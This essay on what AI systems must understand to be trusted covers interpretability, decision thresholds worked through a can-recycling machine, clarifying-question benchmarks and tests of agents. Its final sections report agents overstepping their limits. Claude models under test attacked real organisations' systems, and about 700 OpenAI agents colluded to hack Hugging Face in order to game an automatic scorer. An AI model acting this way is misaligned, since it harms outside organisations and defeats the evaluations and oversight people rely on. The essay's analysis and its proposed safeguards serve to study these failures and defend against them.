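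London's most instructive case is a system that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because doctors were sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the system correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, which was all its data could show, and that nobody should have used it to predict who would die if sent home. He concludes that regulators should approve such systems only for the particular tasks they have been tested on, just as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions.

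This is good advice, but following it takes understanding. Somebody has to notice that predicting deaths is a different task from deciding whom to admit, because the usual care affects who dies. A trial that compared the system's admissions with the doctors' would eventually have revealed the mistake, but only after some harm to the asthma patients. So London's argument shows that the system needn't understand pneumonia as long as the people who limit its use understand it.

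Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people worry too much about whether they can interpret machine-learning systems. In her view, "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to an algorithm, and we can usually deal with the problems that make people ask for interpretability without agreeing on what the word means. If we fear that a system discriminates, for instance, we can check its training data and compare its decisions about different groups.

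Queloz and Beckmann count Krishnan among those who regard the question of AI understanding as idle. But her target is people's ability to interpret a system, not the system's understanding of its subject. Someone could agree with her about interpretability and still want to know whether a system will handle an unusual patient well.

### The doctor with an unusual patient

Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and has to decide how far to trust its surprising diagnosis. Even a score of 95 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis wouldn't be enough to decide this, because a model can get that score by using shortcuts.

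She might look instead at how the model has done with real patients like hers, but she would have to know which similarities matter, such as those in age, symptoms or test results. That depends on what causes the disease, and she doesn't know which disease her patient has. She would have to make the diagnosis herself before she could pick out the relevant cases.

They say she therefore has to ask about the process inside the model, which persists from one case to the next. She could ask whether the model responds to what would change the course of the disease, whether it still succeeds when details that shouldn't matter change, whether its answers to related questions agree, or whether it has found a rule that covers many cases. These questions correspond, respectively, to philosophical accounts of understanding as a grasp of causes, as an ability, as seeing connections and as unification.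 They argue that anyone who tries to avoid the word "understanding" and asks only which outputs to trust ends up asking about understanding anyway.

The argument works for the puzzling patient, but less well for ordinary ones. A clinic that screens thousands of people for diabetic eye disease can check the system's results for a random sample of them and estimate how often it will be right about the rest. Nobody has to decide which patients are alike, because a random sample tends to reflect the whole group, but the estimate applies to future patients only if the same kinds of patient keep coming. The clinic can act on this average, though it still doesn't know how the system will do with a particular patient whose eyes look odd.

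The argument also gives too little support for treating a process that persists as understanding. Aspirin relieved pain in new patients because its chemistry stayed the same, whether or not anyone understood it. A model's shortcut can persist too. The doctor needs a reason to think that the process will work for this patient. The best reason is that the process follows the causes of the disease, though other reasons are possible.

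### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can use a model to understand something in the world even if they can't see how the model works. She says the limit on this understanding is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its subject, which she calls *link uncertainty*, not the model's complexity. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Dermatologists already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to the disease, so there is plenty of evidence that a network could detect cancer this way. She contrasts this with a network that supposedly identifies whether people are gay from photographs of their faces. There is little independent evidence that faces carry this information, so even if the network is often correct, scientists learn hardly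 anything about sexual orientation from it.

Such evidence would help the doctor with her problem about similar cases. Dermatologists know, for example, that melanoma on the soles of the feet or under a nail often looks different from melanoma on the back. They can therefore predict that a network trained on pictures of backs will do badly on feet, even if they haven't tested it or examined its circuits.

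They do need to know roughly what the network responds to. Sullivan grants this in later work, where she says that the broad features a model relies on matter, rather than the details of how it works. If the network had learned to detect the rulers that doctors often lay beside suspicious moles, the evidence about moles would be irrelevant.

The stakes affect how much of this evidence is enough. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that where mistakes could do more harm, people need both more outside evidence for the model and more insight into it. Critics reply that her account fits only a modest kind of understanding. A dermatologist who trusts the network may learn that a mole is cancerous but be unable to explain why, if she can't tell what in the picture the network responded to. The critics seem to be right about understanding why,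 but the evidence for the link matters more for deciding whether to remove the mole.

### A machine that treats cans

Suppose a machine at a recycling yard chooses a treatment for each aerosol can, such as crushing it at once or venting it first. The right treatment earns the yard £1, and a wrong one causes £10 of damage. If the machine leaves a can for a worker, the yard earns nothing, because the worker's time costs as much as the can is worth. By the formula, the machine should act only when its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

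The system judges 95 per cent of familiar cans correctly and 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and one can in ten is unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent. This is above the required accuracy, so the manager lets the system treat every can.

She does make money. A familiar can earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 pounds on average. But an unfamiliar one earns 0.70 − 0.30 × 10 = −2.30 pounds, and these losses cancel more than half the profit from familiar cans. The table compares her policy with some others. The last two rows assume that the machine is as accurate on the cans it treats as on others of the same kind.

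| What the machine does | Per familiar can | Per unfamiliar can | Average over all cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every can | 0.45 | −2.30 | 0.175 |
| Leaves all unfamiliar cans and no others | 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Leaves 80% of unfamiliar cans and 10% of familiar ones | 0.405 | −0.46 | 0.319 |
| Leaves 50% of unfamiliar cans and 30% of familiar ones | 0.315 | −1.15 | 0.169 |

The machine more than doubles the profit by leaving the unfamiliar cans alone, without getting any better at treating cans. An engineer could instead improve its accuracy on familiar cans from 95 to 97 per cent, which would remove two-fifths of its mistakes on them. If the improved machine still treated every can, the yard would earn 0.373 pounds per can, less than it earns when the original machine leaves the unfamiliar cans alone.

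The gain depends on how well the machine recognises unfamiliar cans. In the last row, it recognises so few of them and wrongly leaves so many familiar ones that the yard would do better to let it treat every can. Recognising unfamiliar cans matters more as they become more common. If they made up one in five cans, a machine that treated every can would lose 0.10 pounds per can, while one that left all the unfamiliar cans and no others would still earn 0.36 pounds per can.

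This ability may be part of understanding, or it may be a separate skill that happens to be reliable. The engineer could give the machine a list of brands and have it leave any can whose label isn't on the list. This takes no understanding of cans, and she can test whether it works. Experienced nurses sometimes notice that a patient is "not right" before they can say what is wrong. For the machine, a good record of stating low confidence on unfamiliar cans would serve the same purpose as the list.

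But a list works only if cans with unfamiliar contents also have unfamiliar labels. In the 1970s many manufacturers stopped using CFCs, which don't burn, and switched to propellants such as butane, which do. A can could carry the same name as last year's and be much more dangerous to crush, yet the machine would treat it as familiar. Tom would know that the danger depends on the gas inside, so he would stop trusting the label once he heard about the new propellants, without waiting for a fire. The machine would need new examples or a new list.

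Tom's understanding doesn't guarantee that he will notice, though. He has to hear about the change and think of its consequences while he is busy with other cans, and someone who understands gases perfectly may be too sure of himself to check. So recognising one's limits seems to depend partly on understanding and partly on a habit of checking. A tested skill is enough when a manager can list the ways cases may be unfamiliar. Otherwise, somebody has to understand which differences matter, though that could be the person who supervises the machine.

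### Acting on an output and letting a system act

A doctor who reads a model's diagnosis is in a different position from a hospital that lets the model order the treatment. The doctor can compare the diagnosis with her own examination, ignore it or ask for another test. If she knows that the model is right in about 95 per cent of cases like this one, she may treat that as a reason to accept the diagnosis, and it can be a good reason even if the model understands nothing.

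A doctor who uses a model to read scans needs to know when to overrule it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that whether doctors can see how a model reaches its results matters only so far as it affects how well the model works in new settings and how well doctors and the model decide together. A model that marks the part of a scan that led to its warning helps with these joint decisions, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

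Suppose the worker at the yard reviews everything the machine proposes, stops four out of five wrong treatments and never stops a right one. The average profit rises from 0.175 to 0.775 pounds per can, so the review is worth having if it costs less than 60 pence per can. But if she has come to trust the machine and signs whatever it proposes, the machine is in practice acting by itself, and the profit is 0.175 pounds per can less her wages.

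When a system acts by itself, it isn't clear that norms for action apply to it. Hawthorne and Stanley doubt that artefacts have reasons for acting, even when we can predict their behaviour by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. If they are right, the norm applies to whoever authorises the system. That person makes one decision covering all the cases the system will meet, most of which she will never see, so it isn't enough for her to know that it would handle today's cans correctly.

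Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish a person's action from the trait it shows. Someone who acts on what she knows may do the right thing and still show a bad trait, such as a readiness to bet everything whenever she feels sure. The trait did no harm this time, but it will in some similar case where she is wrong. We might overlook it when judging a single decision. But someone who authorises a machine accepts its traits along with its decisions, so she has to ask what it will do when it is wrong and has no sign that it is wrong.

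She also has to allow for mistakes that repeat. If ten workers each have their own habits, some of them will misjudge a new kind of can, and the others will hear about it. A machine that misjudges the first can of a batch will probably misjudge the next 499 in the same way, at a cost of up to 5,000 pounds if nobody is watching.

If the machine doesn't understand enough for the job, she can change the job. Suppose it treats unfamiliar cans inside a steel cage, which cuts the cost of a mistake from 10 pounds to 1. The threshold for those cans falls from 91 per cent to 50, so a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time may treat them, at an average profit of 40 pence a can before the cost of the cage.

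## Checking that an agent has understood what it was asked to do

The machine at the recycling yard could judge every can correctly and still misunderstand what the manager wanted. If the manager told it to clear the yard before an inspection, it might crush the cans that the inspectors were coming to see.

Suppose an office manager, Ruth, tells an AI assistant to "clean up" a shared folder. She wants the auditors who arrive on Monday to be able to find the signed contracts. The job will succeed if there is one signed copy of each contract, filed under the client's name. The assistant may move files but may delete only exact duplicates. It also needs to know that deleting a file from the folder removes it from everyone's computer, and that a colleague is still working on two of the drafts. An assistant could answer every question about file formats and storage correctly without knowing any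 of this.

### Understanding one's own action

Philosophers of action usually ask how people know what they are doing. O'Brien argues in *Practical Understanding* that a person in full control of her action also understands it. She imagines a woman who walks to the fridge, starts to open it and can't remember what she wanted. The woman knows she is opening the fridge, but she has also been meaning to check the door seal, so she doesn't know whether to pull slowly and feel for resistance or just get the milk.

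O'Brien says that the woman no longer understands the action's "normative structure", meaning the purposes, rules and standards that determine whether it succeeds. Games have such a structure too. Someone who has never seen basketball may learn from a neighbour that a player is taking a free throw and that this should help her team win. But if she kisses a crucifix first and the ball then bounces off the rim, the newcomer can't tell, as a fan immediately could, whether the rules require the kiss or whether she meant the ball to bounce off.

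An assistant that knows only that it is "cleaning up" is in much the same position as this spectator, because it can't tell whether old drafts are clutter or something the auditors need. Ruth can find out how much it understands by asking why it is doing each thing. In O'Brien's example, a woman picking up her car keys says she is driving to the shop. Asked why she doesn't walk, she says she has hurt her foot, and asked whether she could do without milk, she says she needs it for breakfast. The assistant should likewise be able to say that it moved one contract because it was signed and left the draft beside it because a colleague is still editing it.

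Some good answers don't mention a further aim. O'Brien points out that a person may recycle simply because it is right. Similarly, an assistant may be right to leave a colleague's drafts alone, even though this doesn't make the folder tidier. If Ruth asks only how each step contributes to the goal, she won't find out whether the assistant knows the limits on what it may do.

However, O'Brien is writing about people's understanding of their own plans, and an assistant can understand its plan but misunderstand the request. If it takes "clean up" to mean deleting everything more than a year old, it will have a good explanation for every deletion. So Ruth also has to compare its plan with what she asked for.

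Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, distinguishes theoretical understanding, which answers questions about why things are so, from practical understanding, which guides action. A person can have either without the other. The baseball pitcher Phil Niekro mastered the knuckleball, a pitch that flutters in the air, but may well not have known why it flutters, while a physicist might know why but be unable to throw one. Bengson argues that both kinds of understanding consist in having a conception of the thing understood, and that this conception has the same five properties in each case. Many other philosophers treat the two kinds as quite separate.

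The assistant's conception of Ruth's task would first have to be correct and complete. The assistant shouldn't think that she wants the drafts gone, and it should know about the auditors. It also has to see how the parts of the task are connected, for instance that it can't tell which copies are spare until it has found the signed one. Its conception must fit its other beliefs, so the assistant would be muddled if it planned to delete "only its own copies" while believing that deletions affect everyone. It must also have mastered the concepts involved. If it thinks that files with the same name are always duplicates, it will delete something that nobody else has.

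Bengson lets the central features of a thing depend on context. This suits instructions well, since the same two words would mean something different in a folder of holiday photographs. But he requires only that the conception be *able* to guide what the agent does, so an assistant could have an excellent conception of Ruth's task and still do something else.

### How a limit bears on what to do

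Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, discusses a hedge fund manager who can explain why it would be wrong to buy the rights to a medicine that people desperately need and then raise its price, but who doesn't see this as a reason not to do it. Dishaw says that the manager understands why the action is wrong but not how its wrongness bears on what he should do.

One could object that the manager fully understands and just doesn't care. Dishaw replies by imagining a weak-willed manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but can't resist the profit. Only this manager's motivation is at fault, whereas the indifferent manager never reaches that conclusion, so his thinking has also gone wrong. The reply seems fair, although the indifferent manager's thinking may have gone wrong because he doesn't care.

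Dishaw is writing about morality, but his distinction is useful for any limit on a task. Suppose Ruth's folder contains a subfolder labelled "Legal: do not delete". If an assistant deletes it because it thinks the court case is over, Ruth can correct the assistant by saying that the case is still open. But if the assistant can explain exactly why lawyers need the files and still treats the label as irrelevant to tidying, or concludes that it should leave the files alone and deletes them anyway, it already has the information Ruth would give it. Philosophers may disagree about whether the assistant that treats the label as irrelevant has misunderstood its task, but Ruth can't solve the problem by explaining the label again.

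An agent can make the wrong decision and still partly understand its situation. Dishaw describes a journalist who wrongly decides to lie to her family about a dangerous trip. He thinks she partly understands her situation because she has considered both the dishonesty and how much they would worry. Similarly, an assistant that weighs the colleague's work against the auditors' needs and then moves a draft it should have left understands more than one that never thought of the colleague.

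### Agents with incomplete instructions

Ruth's two-word instruction leaves out nearly everything the assistant needs. A good assistant would notice this, find out what it could from the folder and ask her about the rest. Researchers have mostly used software tasks to test whether AI agents do this, because they can check the resulting code by running it.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took 500 reports of problems in real software projects and had a language model write a shorter, vaguer version of each. Agents worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. When the agents had to ask questions, they all solved more problems than with the short report alone, up to 74 per cent more. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full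 reports, while Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent of its own.

In another experiment, the agents received either a full or a short report and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers told them either that they could ask if anything was unclear or that asking was critical to success.

| Agent | Failed to ask about a short report (mild / strong prompt) | Asked about a full report (mild / strong prompt) |
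|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly every report, whether or not anything was missing, so its questions are no better evidence of noticing a gap than Qwen's silence. Only Sonnet 4 improved at both asking when it needed to and not asking otherwise.

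Agents also differed in how well they used the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got about the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 40 per cent of the problems and Haiku 27 per cent. Qwen sometimes learned from the user which files to change and then searched for them anyway. The Sonnet models did well with fewer questions because they explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Similarly, Ruth's assistant shouldn't ask her which files are duplicates, since it can compare them itself. The simulated users in the study were probably more cooperative than real ones, and most of the agents tested are now old.

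*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, given to newer agents. It has 300 tasks, half in software and half about finding answers in databases. Each task has three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. For example, one request is for the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick, and another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows how often each agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

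| Agent | Databases: full information | Databases: must decide when to ask | Software: full information | Software: must decide when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The agents evidently understood databases and software well enough to do most of the tasks. They failed because they started work without knowing what the task was, and often without noticing that they didn't know. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent.

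Success falls so steeply partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never complete without asking, and because one unfilled gap is enough to fail. If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently of the others, it will ask about all four in only 13 per cent of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is about one in three. Claude's 39 per cent is therefore roughly what we should expect from an agent that notices most gaps but seldom all of them. Many gaps in everyday instructions are harmless, so agents will usually do better than this at work.

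Most of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun. When Claude could read the request for a database task but not look at the data, it asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could do both. So even if the assistant discusses the task with Ruth before it starts, it will need to come back to her when it finds the subfolder marked "Legal".

It would also be a poor assistant if it asked her about everything. Trinh and colleagues measure the share of the gaps that an agent asks about (*R*) and the share of its questions that are relevant (*P*), and combine them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that needs 50 questions to cover four out of five gaps has an *R* of 0.8 and a *P* of 0.08, so it scores about 0.145. When the researchers trained a smaller model to improve this kind of score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on one kind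 of task also helped with the other, so knowing when to ask seems to be partly a general skill.

If the assistant can ask only one question, it should ask the one whose answer will help most. Suppose it would do the job Ruth gave it properly 10 per cent of the time with no more information, 40 per cent if it knew only the purpose, 20 per cent if it knew only what it may delete, and 90 per cent if it knew both. Learning the purpose adds 30 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 50. Learning what it may delete adds 10 or 50, an average of 30. Mathematicians call this average the *Shapley value*. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses it to compare kinds of missing information in 700 incomplete software tasks, and also considers whether users can answer the questions. Ruth, for example, may know why she wants the folder tidied but not which file formats the auditors can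 open.

In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), an agent may ask up to three or up to ten questions, then must write a fuller description of the task before another model acts on it. Ruth could ask the assistant for a similar page describing what it will move, what it will delete and how it will determine when it has finished. She could correct a misunderstanding on that page more easily than after the assistant had changed the folder.

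### Agents that acted on real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computers of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case, the test required a Claude model to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look. The models could in fact reach the internet, because Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment had misunderstood each other.

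All three models therefore started with a mistaken view of the situation because of their instructions. They responded differently to signs that their targets were real. An internal research model attacked one company's system, then stopped when it realised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise. This looks like a misunderstanding, since the model kept to the limit once it had the facts right, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

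Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software online, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, so it understood how the limit affected what it should do. But it persuaded itself that the setting was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. This was again a mistaken belief, but the model reached it on poor evidence, and it allowed the model to carry on. Anthropic says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

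Claude Opus 4.7 is the hardest case to classify. It attacked the same organisation in four runs and eventually recognised in all of them that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which would be a mistake about what was permitted rather than about what was real. Anthropic later gives this explanation for every run in which the model knew the system was real and continued, but its account of the incident mentions this reasoning in only two. Based on that account, the other two runs look more like disregard than a mistake.

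Anthropic considers the incidents more a failure in running the tests than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' conduct matches what people want. It thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly said which systems they could attack. This is plausible, but the company is judging its own models, and it warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what it did.

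OpenAI's agents had a clearer view of their limits when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on a security test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. A mistake in the test had made many of their tasks impossible. They hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

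The agents wrongly thought the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way. But according to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers". If they had known how the scorer worked, they would presumably have cheated in a simpler way.

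This record mainly shows agents that knew what the limits were and disregarded them. Dishaw might compare them to the indifferent hedge fund manager and say that they didn't understand how the limits should affect what they did. Even so, a clearer statement of what was out of scope would have told them nothing new.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They base their account of the agents' motives on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. But an agent that calls an action unethical and then takes it has evidently considered whether the action is ethical.

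### Testing for disregard

Ruth can test for both faults on a copy of the folder. She first asks the assistant to state what it may and may not delete. She then gives it a job that it can't finish within those limits, such as freeing 50 gigabytes when the exact duplicates take up only 30. It should free the 30 and report that it can't do the rest. Better instructions are unlikely to help if it states the rule correctly and deletes the legal files anyway, but they probably will if it deletes those files only when nobody has mentioned the rule.

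She shouldn't tell the assistant that the folder is a copy, because it might then treat the limits as part of a game. She could also leave a few signs that the files may not be real and see whether it uses them as an excuse. An assistant that isn't sure should leave the files alone or ask.

Even if the agent passes, it may behave differently when a limit blocks it in a way she didn't anticipate. An agent can fully understand its task and still go beyond it, so she needs protection that doesn't depend on its understanding. She can let it move files but not delete them, have it list the duplicates for her to remove, and keep a backup it can't reach. She should test these barriers too, since OpenAI's agents found a way around the one meant to keep them separate.
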